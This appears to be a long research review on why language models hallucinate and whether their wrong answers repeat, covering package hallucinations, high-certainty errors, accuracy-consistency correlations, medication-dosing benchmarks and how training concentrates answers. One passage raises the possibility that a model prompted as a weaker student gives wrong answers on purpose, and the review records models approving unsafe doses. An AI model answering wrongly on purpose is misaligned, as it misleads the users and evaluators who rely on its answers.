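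Some invented package names spread. Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, describes an experiment by Bar Lanyado, who noticed that models repeatedly told users to install "huggingface-cli", when the correct name is "huggingface[cli]". Lanyado published a harmless package under the invented name, and it had 30,000 downloads in three months.

Asking a model a different question can expose an invention that repeating the prompt would miss. Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether Python package names, some real and some invented, were valid. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek were right more than 75% of the time about names from their own code, while CodeLlama accepted nearly every name as valid.

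### Wrong answers to questions a model can answer

If a model invents a package and then correctly denies that the package exists, ignorance cannot fully explain the error. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in answers to general-knowledge questions. They tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each with and without training to follow instructions, and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

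The researchers first selected questions that a model answered correctly in one greedy answer and in five samples at a temperature of 0.5. They then put text before each question and kept the cases in which the greedy answer became wrong. One version of the text reads like a child asking for help with a school project. Another describes two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard test that they only need to pass. The researchers then measured how certain the model was of its wrong answer, using the probability of the first token, the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

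Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers had certainty above the cutoff. Training to follow instructions made this worse. About a fifth of wrong answers had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base Mistral model and at least 0.9 in the instruction-trained version.

These high-certainty errors also recurred on the same questions more often than chance would predict. One comparison used the instruction-trained Mistral on TriviaQA, with certainty measured by token probability. The questions that drew such errors with the child's text and those that did so with the Alice and Bob text overlapped by 36% (the number of questions in both groups divided by the number in either), compared with 8% for randomly chosen wrong answers. The gap was narrower with semantic entropy, at 19% and 7%.

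The Alice and Bob text is a questionable test because Bob, the weaker student, is the one who answers, so a model playing Bob might give a wrong answer on purpose. The child's text doesn't have this problem, and it also produced high-certainty errors.

Such errors don't fit neatly into the division between stable and unstable, because the model's answers are largely consistent when resampled under each prompt but contradict each other between prompts. Under the altered prompt, the model would usually repeat its wrong answer, so resampling would not reveal the mistake. Removing the extra text would reveal it, because the model answers the plain question correctly every time. Tan and colleagues' study used one prompt per question, so an error like this would count as consistent.

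In a follow-up paper, *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested whether the models really had the knowledge. They altered the models' internal states to try to make answers more factual, which should help only if the model contains the right answer. This removed up to 22% of the errors on facts the models had seemed to know, and less than 8% of the errors on facts they had not. High-certainty errors on known facts made up 9% to 43% of cases. A probe trained specifically on these errors did only 1 to 5 percentage points better than general-purpose methods.

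### Repeated errors in newer models

Most of these studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, but *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* includes a small test of a newer one, Claude Opus 4.7, with ten samples for each of 48 GPQA-Diamond questions. At least 80% of the samples agreed on 88% of the questions, and the majority answer was wrong on 36% of those, or about 15 questions. The majority answer was wrong on about 20 questions in all, so for roughly three quarters of them the model gave the same wrong answer at least 80% of the time.

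The same study found signs that models from different companies share these errors. Of the 14 questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong, they chose the same wrong option on ten, when about five would be expected by chance. GPT-4.1 and Opus 4.7 did so on six of 12, against about three expected by chance, but these numbers are too small to be conclusive.

GPT-4.1 repeated some errors even when the prompts differed. Students in a graduate course each wrote their own prompts for the model, and on 28% of the GPQA questions it was confidently wrong for every student who tried the question. However, an average of only 2.5 students tried each question, and some of the questions appear to have faulty answer keys. The earlier shuffling test showed that the order of the options also accounts for some of the agreement.

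Open-ended questions avoid the problem with multiple-choice options. On SimpleQA, Wang and colleagues reported 83.5% agreement and 48.2% accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6. Even if all samples agreed on every question the model got right, the most common answer must have made up at least 68% of the samples, on average, on the other questions. Some of those answers may have been abstentions, so this figure is not a rate of repeated falsehoods. Neither study tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

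## Studies that measure accuracy and consistency on the same questions

A model's consistent answers tend to be right more often than its inconsistent ones, as Wu and colleagues found on SimpleQA. Whether more consistent models are also more accurate is a separate question.

The two comparisons can give opposite results. Let a be the share of questions that a model gets right, r its average consistency on those questions, and w its average consistency on the questions it gets wrong. Its overall consistency is then

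C = a × r + (1 − a) × w.

A more accurate model can be less consistent overall. For example, a weak model might be right on 40% of questions, with a consistency of 0.95 when it is right and 0.90 when it is wrong, for an overall consistency of 0.92. A stronger model might be right on 60%, with a consistency of 0.95 when it is right and 0.60 when it is wrong, for an overall consistency of 0.81. In both models, a change of answer is a warning sign because right answers are more stable than wrong ones. The stronger model is still less consistent overall because its wrong answers vary more.

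### No correlation on TruthfulQA

Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022), in *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, collected 3,962 rewordings of TruthfulQA's 817 questions. They tested four sizes of OPT, from 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, on these rewordings, and tested a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a sample of 100 questions. To measure consistency, they used small language models to classify whether pairs of answers had the same meaning. To measure accuracy, they compared the text of each answer with TruthfulQA's reference answers.

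They conclude that accuracy and consistency do not correlate. But every correlation they report comes from one model, OPT-2.7B, so the finding concerns differences between that model's answers, not between models. Volunteers' judgments of which answers were consistent correlated at −0.10 with both accuracy scores.

These low correlations are weak evidence that accuracy and consistency are unrelated. The two accuracy scores correlated at only 0.48 with each other, so at least one of them was a poor measure of truth. Noise in the measure of either property pulls the correlation between them toward zero, even when the properties are related.

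The published averages allow a comparison of only five models. Under greedy decoding, the OPT model with the highest accuracy score (41.6 out of 100) was the least consistent (17.1), and the one with the lowest accuracy score (35.2) was the most consistent (37.6). Calculated from the averages, the correlation between accuracy and consistency is −0.93 across the four OPT models. GPT-3 scored highest on both measures (59.0 for accuracy and 62.2 for consistency), and including it changes the correlation to +0.76, so the sign depends on one model.

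A follow-up used eight models, including Llama 2 13B, Flan-T5 XL and a later version of GPT-3 called text-davinci-003. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, again conclude that the two properties are independent, and again take their correlations from one model, text-davinci-003. One of these correlations is not small. A consistency score based on semantic entropy correlated at 0.44 with one of the accuracy scores, slightly more than the two accuracy scores correlated with each other (0.41). (Entropy normally falls as consistency rises, but the researchers seem to have reversed its sign, because it also correlated at +0.83 with human judgments of consistency.)

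Among the eight models, however, those with higher average consistency under rewording were, if anything, less accurate on average. The correlation between consistency and accuracy is −0.47 on one accuracy score and −0.77 on the other. The benchmark targets falsehoods that people often repeat, and all of the models date from 2023 or earlier.

### Opposite trends in small and large models

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and SciQ. GPT-4o mini wrote five rewordings of each of about 53,000 questions, and the answer options stayed in the same order. A model counted as consistent on a question if it chose the same option under the original wording and all five rewordings. On average, the models did so for about 70% to 85% of questions, depending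 on the benchmark.

Accuracy and consistency had a correlation of −0.51 among models with up to 15 billion parameters and +0.79 among larger models. Each data point is one model on one benchmark, so both correlations reflect differences between benchmarks as well as between models. An easy benchmark can raise every model's accuracy and consistency, producing a positive correlation even among equally good models.

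Six of the 25 small models that Lunardi and colleagues tested most likely chose the same option number for every question. Their accuracy scores are almost identical, for example 22% on ARC-C, 25% on HellaSwag, 23% on MMLU and 27% on OpenBookQA. The six include the 560-million-parameter Bloom and a Mistral model about twenty times its size, which would be unlikely to match so closely if each were guessing at random. A model that always chooses the same option is perfectly consistent, and its accuracy is the share of questions for which that option is correct. This explanation is simpler than the one Lunardi and colleagues suggest, which is that weak models repeat an answer because they barely understand the question.

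These six models could account for much of the negative correlation. If so, little can be inferred from it about small models that do try to answer. Lunardi and colleagues do not report the correlation without these six.

The group of larger models contains nothing similar. Its least accurate model averages 72%, and a model that accurate has to be fairly consistent, so part of the +0.79 follows from arithmetic. Faulty rewordings could also contribute, because they lower both accuracy and consistency. The researchers leave a manual check of the rewordings to future work. None of the 34 models is newer than 2024.

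### Same accuracy, different stability

*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to measure accuracy and consistency together. It tested 16 open models on eight benchmarks. The models have 2.8 to 30 billion parameters and come from the GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Pythia, Bloom, Llama and OPT families. The newest is Llama 3 8B, from 2024.

The wording of the questions mostly stayed the same. For some benchmarks, the researchers changed the order or choice of the worked examples before the question, and for others they changed the order of the answer options. They used paraphrases in the main experiments only on Wiki-FACTOR, which is based on Wikipedia text, and did not check that these preserved the meaning. The results therefore mainly concern consistency when the question stays the same but the rest of the prompt changes.

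Ganesh and colleagues use two measures of consistency. Ambiguity is the share of questions on which at least two versions of the prompt produce different choices. Self-consistency, which is unrelated to the voting technique of the same name, is the probability that two randomly chosen versions produce the same choice. It is the agreement rate calculated over prompts instead of samples. Ambiguity is much stricter, because a question counts as ambiguous even if the model changes its answer under only one prompt out of 50, which still gives an agreement rate of 0.96.

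The researchers call a question stable if its agreement rate is at least 0.8. With 20 versions of the prompt, this means a model can depart from its usual answer at most twice. They then sort the results into three groups.

- Stable truths are right answers that meet the threshold.
- Stable errors are wrong answers that meet it.
- Randomness covers all the other answers, including those that are right under the benchmark's standard prompt.

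The third group includes right answers because a user who phrased the prompt differently might have received a wrong one. In one example from this group, Llama 3 8B Instruct gave different answers under different prompts when asked whether a tortoise or a hare is faster. The same model made a stable error in saying that Rosa Parks was the first person in the civil rights movement to refuse to give up a bus seat to a white passenger, since Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier.

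Two models with nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in consistency. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama 2 13B Chat scored 34.8% and Llama 3 8B Instruct 34.6%. Across 20 orders of the answer options, their scores varied little, with standard deviations of 0.42 and 0.23 percentage points. But Llama 2 changed its answer in at least one order on 61% of the questions, compared with 31% for Llama 3.

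These figures also set a minimum on how often each model repeated an error. Llama 3 gave the same answer under all 20 orders on 69% of the questions. Its accuracy was about 35%, so it can have been right every time on at most about 35% of the questions, and it must have given the same wrong answer every time on at least 34%. For Llama 2, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 5%. A user who reordered the options to look for mistakes could therefore learn much less from Llama 3, even though it was more consistent and no less accurate.

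Some of the mistakes may come from the benchmark. Ganesh and colleagues point out that several Med-HALT questions refer to images that the models do not receive.

### How the choice of questions changes the correlation

Ganesh and colleagues publish accuracy and ambiguity for each model, so readers can compare the models on one benchmark at a time. In the table, stability is the share of questions on which a model's answer never changed. A positive correlation means the more accurate models were more stable.

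| Benchmark | What varied | Prompt versions | Models | Correlation of accuracy and stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Order of worked examples | 50 | 16 | −0.01 |
| Med-HALT | Order of options | 20 | 16 | −0.09 |
| Wiki-FACTOR | Wording | 10 | 16 | −0.47 |
| CommonsenseQA | Choice of worked examples | 50 | 14 | +0.97 |

Accuracy and consistency show no relation on two benchmarks, a moderate negative correlation on the third and an almost perfect positive one on the fourth. The models are the same throughout, except for two missing from the last row, so the correlation is not a fixed property of the models.

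On CommonsenseQA, the more accurate models were also more consistent. The Pythia, Bloom, OPT and GPT-J models scored between 25% and 37% and changed their answers on 76% to 95% of questions. The Llama models scored between 68% and 78% and changed their answers on 32% to 48%. The relation is positive because w in the formula above was low for the weaker models, so higher accuracy replaced unstable answers with stable ones.

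On TruthfulQA, most of the errors were stable, which makes w nearly as high as r. If a model learns that Claudette Colvin refused to give up her bus seat before Rosa Parks did, one stable answer replaces another and the model's consistency stays the same. Accuracy can therefore rise a lot without affecting consistency. The correlation could even be negative, if the weakest models have not learned the popular falsehoods that somewhat better models repeat. That would fit the OPT results that Raj and colleagues reported in 2022.

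The answer format can also produce a negative correlation between accuracy and consistency, because a model that cannot do a task may choose the same option every time. On FEVER, where models judge whether claims are true, Bloom 7.1B scored 50.0%, no better than guessing, and changed its answer on only 0.6% of questions. OPT 6.7B scored only slightly better, at 55.5%, but changed its answer on 99%. A study with many models like Bloom would find that weak models are consistent, as Lunardi and colleagues did, while a study with many like OPT would find them inconsistent.

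The −0.47 correlation on Wiki-FACTOR deserves less weight than the other figures because it depends on small differences. Ambiguity there ranged only from 37% to 48% across the 16 models, and unchecked paraphrases could account for some of that variation.

### Do detectors find inconsistency instead of error?

Ganesh and colleagues also argue that methods for detecting hallucinations detect "consistency, not correctness". They tested four methods on three benchmarks.

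- Perplexity measures how improbable the model finds the answer it chose.
- Entropy measures how evenly its probability is spread over the options.
- Surprisal compares the model's internal representation of the question with and without the answer.
- SelfCheck asks the model whether its answer is correct and takes the probability of "Yes".

Despite its name, the last method does not compare samples as SelfCheckGPT does, so the test does not cover the resampling detectors described earlier.

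For each model, the researchers averaged a method's scores over right answers and over wrong ones, which gave 16 pairs of averages. They used a Wilcoxon test to estimate how likely such differences would be if the method did not distinguish right from wrong answers. They repeated the procedure for stable and unstable answers. The table shows the p-values, and a value below 0.05 is conventionally treated as evidence of a real difference.

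| Benchmark and comparison | Perplexity | Entropy | Surprisal | SelfCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, right and wrong | 0.899 | 0.063 | 0.782 | 0.065 |
| TruthfulQA, stable and unstable | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.025 | <0.001 |
| Wiki-FACTOR, right and wrong | 0.039 | <0.001 | 0.231 | 0.001 |
| Wiki-FACTOR, stable and unstable | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.003 | 0.058 |
| Med-HALT, right and wrong | <0.001 | 0.404 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
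| Med-HALT, stable and unstable | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.008 | <0.001 |

Stable and unstable answers differ in 11 of the 12 tests, which supports the first half of the claim. But right and wrong answers also differ in six of the 12, which contradicts the second half. They don't differ in any of the four tests on TruthfulQA, as one would expect, since its questions were chosen because they invite popular falsehoods. They differ in six of the eight tests on the other two benchmarks.

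Two of the methods, entropy and perplexity, are linked to stability almost by definition, because they are calculated from the same probabilities that determine the model's answer. The answer was the option whose text the model assigned the highest probability. Entropy is high when several options have similar probabilities, and a small change to the prompt can then change which option ranks highest.

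The p-values are also a poor measure of how useful a detector would be. A method could get a very low p-value by giving wrong answers a slightly higher average score in all 16 models, even if the scores of right and wrong answers overlapped almost completely. Conversely, averaging can hide some of a detector's power, as Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge. An AUROC for each model would have directly measured how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The 16 models are not independent either, since many are different sizes of the same model.

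When the researchers repeated the analysis with a stability threshold of 0.7, the p-values for comparing right and wrong answers also changed, without explanation, even though the threshold does not affect whether an answer is right. The p-value rose from below 0.001 to 0.072 for perplexity on Med-HALT, and from 0.001 to 0.176 for SelfCheck on Wiki-FACTOR. Only four of the 12 tests then separated right from wrong answers. Something else must have differed between the two analyses, so the exact count of six is unreliable.

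The evidence supports the weaker claim that these simple methods detect instability more reliably than error in models from 2024 or earlier. Tan and colleagues provide stronger evidence for a similar point, because they measured AUROC when comparing errors that vary with errors that repeat.

### Dosing questions and everyday facts

Newer models also repeat wrong answers. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduced DoseBench, a set of 230 questions about taking acetaminophen (paracetamol) or ibuprofen. The right answer to each is yes, no, or that the question doesn't give enough information to decide. For example, the right answer to "Can I take 1500mg of paracetamol at once?" is no, because the limit for a single dose is 1,000 mg.

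Kousar and colleagues had eight models answer each question five times. They took the most common answer as the model's final answer and measured consistency as the share of the five that matched it. The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, shows the lowest average consistency each model could have had on the questions it got wrong. This minimum assumes that the model's answers never varied on the questions it got right.

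| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Minimum consistency when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 62.2% | 87.4% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 57.8% | 90.6% | 78% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 54.8% | 93.6% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.3% | 92.6% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.0% | 86.0% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.0% | 82.9% | 64% |
| Llama 3 8B | 49.6% | 80.5% | 61% |
| Mistral 7B | 44.8% | 85.1% | 73% |

GPT-5.6-terra was the most consistent model, but it was wrong on nearly half of the questions and usually repeated its wrong answers. A program that always answered "no" would be perfectly consistent and 49.6% accurate. The most accurate model, GPT-5.4-mini, ranked only fourth for consistency. Across all eight models, the correlation between accuracy and consistency is about +0.45, which could easily be due to chance with so few models.

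Some of these stable errors are closer to abstention than to hallucination, and not all are dangerous. Of the 114 questions where the correct answer was no, GPT-5.6-terra got 59 wrong but approved the forbidden dose in only 17. In nearly all the others, it presumably replied that it could not tell. GPT-4o-mini had almost the same accuracy and consistency but approved 48% of the forbidden doses, compared with GPT-5.6-terra's 15%. Neither accuracy nor consistency reveals this difference, which is what matters most to someone about to take a pill.

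The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has begun to score current chatbots on both accuracy and consistency. Its researchers put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks and graded repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* lists factuality and consistency as separate criteria, alongside transparency, timeliness and civic responsibility. It defines consistency as giving materially the same answer both over time and when the question is reworded.

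In the first results, from October 2026, many answers were accurate and there were few clear failures of consistency. According to Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, recurring problems included chatbots presenting outdated figures as current and rules for one part of the UK as applying everywhere. A chatbot could repeat either mistake every day and still score well for consistency.

The questions were asked over ten weeks, so, unlike in a laboratory test, a policy and therefore the right answer could change during the study. A chatbot that kept its old answer would then be consistent but wrong. Full Fact's separate timeliness score should help to distinguish these cases. Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate how accuracy and consistency correlate.

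### When a model judges its own answers

Another kind of consistency seems to be associated with more mistakes. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) measures how often a model agrees with itself when it evaluates something it has produced. In one of the paper's 12 tests, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then answers the rewritten question. If it chooses another option, it has contradicted itself.

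This generator-evaluator consistency differs from both resampling and paraphrase consistency. A model that wrote a different example of a concept every time and approved all of them would be perfectly consistent in this sense.

Mancoridis and Hitzig tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They compared each model's consistency with how often it reproduced medical mistakes from a collection that doctors had checked. Their statistical analysis controlled for accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

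The more self-consistent models reproduced more of the mistakes. On a consistency scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, a score 0.2 higher is associated with about 25% higher odds of reproducing a mistake (log-odds coefficient 1.116, p = 0.036). The p-value accounts for similarities among results from the same model and the same medical concept.

This evidence is fragile because it covers only ten models and much of it depends on one test, in which a model gives a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it. Leaving that test out substantially weakened the link. Mancoridis and Hitzig note that a common mistake on the collection's medical questions is similar, with models giving broadly correct advice but omitting a warning or failing to say when to seek urgent care. A model that tolerates incomplete answers could therefore do badly on these questions even if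 it is generally consistent. The researchers also say that more work is needed to separate consistency from a tendency to answer yes.

The link disappeared when medical concepts were compared within each model, with the coefficient falling to 0.147 (p = 0.66). A hospital choosing among these ten models might treat high self-agreement as a reason for extra checks, but a doctor already using one of them could not use self-agreement to predict which topics the model would get wrong.

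## Why models guess and why they repeat mistakes

The correlation between accuracy and consistency depends on which models and questions researchers choose, so it can't settle whether hallucination and inconsistency share a cause. Another approach is to take each known cause and work out how it should affect a model's answers when someone asks the same question repeatedly. It might make the model give various wrong answers, repeat one wrong answer, or sometimes answer wrongly when it usually gets the question right.

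### Missing knowledge

Kalai and colleagues proved that training can lead a model to state falsehoods even if its training text contains none. They start from a task that is easier than answering questions, which is judging whether a given answer is valid. Half of the answers in this task are valid and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do the task with a simple rule: accept an answer if the model gives it more than a threshold probability. Kalai and colleagues show that

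rate of false answers ≥ 2 × rate of misjudged answers − a small correction − δ,

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays the correction is 2/364, about half a percentage point.

If a person's birthday is missing from the training text, the model can't tell the true date from the 364 false ones, because birthdays follow no pattern. When it judges whether a given answer is correct, it is therefore wrong half the time. A calibrated model gives false answers at about twice the rate at which it misjudges them, so if it names a date, it is almost certain to be wrong.

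How often this happens depends on how many questions concern facts that the text lacks. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate such a number from the items that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only ones about that person, then about 20% of further statements from the same source would concern someone new. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The facts seen once are used only to make this estimate. A model may memorize all of them and still err on the facts it never saw. Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier version, without questions or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

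The guaranteed minimum is below 20%, because the exact bound also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples, the minimum is about 8%.

Later training could teach the model to abstain instead. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't, because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess that might be right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for abstaining.

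### Whether a guess repeats

This theory sets a minimum on how often guesses are wrong, but it doesn't determine whether they repeat. Suppose two models have no information about people's birthdays. One picks a random date every time and the other always answers 15 June. Over many people, both are wrong about 364 times in 365. But two answers from the first model match only about once in 365 tries, while the second model's answers always match.

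The two models differ in calibration. The second puts all its probability on an answer that is right one time in 365, which pretraining penalizes. To show that their minimum is nearly exact, Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model that spreads its guesses evenly over the possible answers when it has not seen the fact. Asked three times for an unfamiliar birthday, that model would give three different dates 99% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 also gave three different dates. A calibrated model that lacks a fact will therefore tend to change its wrong answer when asked again, but an uncalibrated model could repeat its guess.

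Another of their examples involves a model that is too simple for its task. It predicts each word from the previous two, so it cannot distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from the same sentence beginning with "He". Its error rate over the two sentences must be at least one half. If it always continues with "her mind", it is right in the first sentence and makes a stable error in the second. If it chooses between "her" and "his" at random, it is unstable in both sentences but has the same error rate.

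Grading that rewards guessing also favors settling on one guess. Suppose a correct answer scores one point, and a model's evidence gives three candidate answers a 40, 30 and 30 percent chance of being right. Answering in those proportions scores an average of 0.34 points per question, but always giving the first answer scores 0.40. If the candidates are equally likely, repeating one answer scores the same as varying it. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) makes the related point that rewarding only correct answers in training gives every wrong answer zero, whether or not the wrong answers agree.

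### Partial knowledge

A model can know a fact to varying degrees. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, graded these degrees for one model, Google's PaLM 2-S. They put each question into ten prompts with different worked examples. For each prompt they took one greedy answer and 16 samples at a temperature of 0.5, making 170 answers per question.

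| Category | When the model is right | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | In every greedy answer | 24% | Ernest Holmes founded Science of Mind |
| MaybeKnown | In some greedy answers | 23% | The capital of Toledo District is Punta Gorda (it also answered Belmopan) |
| WeaklyKnown | Only in some sampled answers | 17% | Scott McGrew is a journalist (it also answered film director, actor and musician) |
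| Unknown | Never | 36% | Benedict is in Hubbard County (it answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas) |

A fact counts as HighlyKnown only if all ten greedy answers match the reference, and therefore one another, so models answer HighlyKnown questions consistently by definition. The Unknown category doesn't require consistency. A fact would count as Unknown whether the model gave the same false answer 170 times or gave 170 different false answers.

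The Benedict example also shows that an ambiguous question can make a model look ignorant. Several American towns are named Benedict, so some of the scattered answers might be true of a different one.

The categories also predict accuracy after fine-tuning, which is not part of their definition. After fine-tuning on other facts, with training stopped early, PaLM 2-S correctly answered at least 95% of HighlyKnown test questions and at most 2% of Unknown ones. But when Gekhman and colleagues trained it on Unknown facts until it had memorized them all, its accuracy on HighlyKnown questions fell to 56%. They suggest that it had learned to produce answers that were not based on its existing knowledge. If so, training can make a model guess on questions it used to answer reliably, though they did not measure whether the new errors repeated. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to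 Fix It* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points on HighlyKnown facts and by more on MaybeKnown ones, so the facts a model recalled less consistently were also easier to lose.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use a similar test to sort confident errors by cause. They try 30 rewordings of a question along with different instructions and sampling settings. If any of these produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion and conclude that the model can access the fact. If none does, they call it a confabulation and suggest that the fact is absent or out of reach. (For Farquhar and colleagues, a confabulation is an error that changes arbitrarily. Here it is one that nothing corrects, even if the wrong answer keeps changing.)

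But a single right answer may be a lucky guess, as with Faghih and colleagues' rewordings. For the typical semantic illusion, the Gemma model was right on 17% of the 30 rewordings and the Llama model on 13%, about what guessing among six to eight plausible candidates would give. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) suggests that when a model answers a question correctly but gets its paraphrase wrong, it may hold the fact and retrieve it unreliably. The right answer in that case could also be a lucky guess.

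A model with partial knowledge of either sort should give different wrong answers when asked the same question repeatedly, and sometimes the right one. Under greedy decoding, it can also repeat the same wrong answer if that answer is slightly more probable than the right one.

### Facts that a model holds but does not state

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) gives the best evidence on recent models. The study tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model "encodes" a fact if it can usually supply the fact after reading the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. It "knows" the fact if it is usually right on all four questions about it, with two wordings in each direction. For example, one direction asks where Oasis played their first gig, and the other asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

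GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% when they did not reason first. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models encoded but could not recall directly.

These figures suggest that missing knowledge explains few of the leading models' errors on facts from Wikipedia, although it may explain more of their errors on facts that Wikipedia lacks. The gap between encoding and knowing is partly due to how the terms are defined. A model needs only one success to encode a fact but four to know it, so the facts it "failed to recall" include some that it got right under three of the four questions. The passages average more than 100 words, which gives the model clues that a short question doesn't. If a model can recall a fact only when asked in certain ways, its answers should change with the question, even if it gives the same answer each time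 a question is repeated.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts that a model encodes but almost never outputs. They asked Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, and sampled 1,000 answers per question at temperature 1. They then trained a probe to score answers from the model's internal states, and compared the probe's rankings with those based on the model's output probabilities.

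On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The researchers added the right answer to the list for these questions, and the probe ranked it above every wrong one on 9% of all questions. In those cases, the model's internal states seemed to contain enough information to identify an answer that it had failed to produce in 1,000 attempts. Grading errors could affect the 9% figure, because one mislabelled answer can change whether a ranking counts as perfect.

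One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, against about 1% for "Volvo". If two answers were sampled, both would be "BMW" at least 58% of the time. Yet the probe ranked both correct names, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above every BMW answer. When a model has hidden knowledge of this kind, its errors should be mostly stable, and they are not caused by ignorance.

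### What the pattern of answers reveals

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested whether different patterns of error correspond to different internal states. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question, at a temperature of 1, from each of four models: Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, both with and without training to follow instructions. They sorted the questions by the pattern of answers and trained probes to predict each pattern from the model's internal states during its greedy answer. In the table, AUROC measures how well a probe separates one pattern from all the others, and the ranges cover the four models.

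| Pattern over 30 samples | Definition | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Declines at least half the time | 0.85 to 0.88 |
| Consistently right | Right at least half the time | 0.81 to 0.88 |
| Consistently wrong | Same wrong answer at least half the time | 0.59 to 0.67 |
| Two competing answers | One right and one wrong, each at least five times and at similar rates | 0.61 to 0.68 |
| Many answers | More than ten different answers | 0.84 to 0.90 |

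It is easy to predict from a model's internal states that it will give inconsistent answers, but much harder to predict that it will repeat an error. This difficulty with repeated errors fits Tan and colleagues' later results, which used a stricter definition of repetition.

Some of the repeated errors did not come from ignorance either. When Orgad and colleagues used a probe to choose among Mistral's 30 answers to each question, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in some categories, including questions where the model usually repeated a wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one. The probe improved accuracy only slightly on questions the model mostly got right.

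### False and outdated text

The popular falsehoods that TruthfulQA targets come from errors in the training text. Kalai and colleagues list such errors among the causes of hallucination and note that later training reduces some of the resulting falsehoods, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Outdated text has a similar effect, so a model whose training text ends before an election may keep naming the previous officeholder.

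Errors from this cause should be stable only to the extent that the training text is one-sided. Suppose 80% of the pages on a subject repeat a myth and 20% correct it. A model that reproduces those proportions will state the myth in 80% of its answers at temperature 1, and two answers will agree 68% of the time. If a single token decides between the answers, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the myth's share to 94%, which makes the error look like a firm belief even though the model has learned nothing new.

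### How later training concentrates answers

Reinforcement learning, which makes responses that score well more likely, can have the same effect as a lower temperature. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which the model favors responses that have succeeded, so it explores fewer alternatives, finds fewer new successes and narrows its range of responses further. In *DeReason* (2026), the entropy of a base model's output fell from about 2.0 to below 0.10 during such training.

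Reinforcement learning can concentrate a model's answers on wrong answers as well as right ones. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) compared two small Qwen2.5 models before and after reinforcement learning, sampling 256 responses per question and grouping them by final answer. The answers became more concentrated at every level of difficulty, including on questions that the base model almost never got right, where the trained model often settled on a wrong answer. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that this kind of training raised Llama 3.1 8B's confidence in its responses and narrowed the gap in probability between right and wrong ones.

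Training can therefore turn an unstable error into a stable one without changing what the model knows. But answers may not be as stable when a question is reworded as when it is repeated. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports that Llama 2 Chat is more sensitive to wording than its base model, because differences between wordings account for a larger share of the variation in its answers. That share can grow even if wording matters no more than before. For example, if variation between wordings stays at 0.1 while variation within each wording falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the share rises from 20% to 50%.

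### Variation that has nothing to do with knowledge

Random sampling can make a model miss answers it would otherwise get right. In *Inside-Out*, the three models averaged 21.2% accuracy with greedy decoding, but an answer picked at random from the samples was right only 13.3% of the time. Taking the most common answer raised accuracy to 22.0%. The extra errors came from the random choice of tokens, so they are unstable and don't reflect a gap in knowledge.

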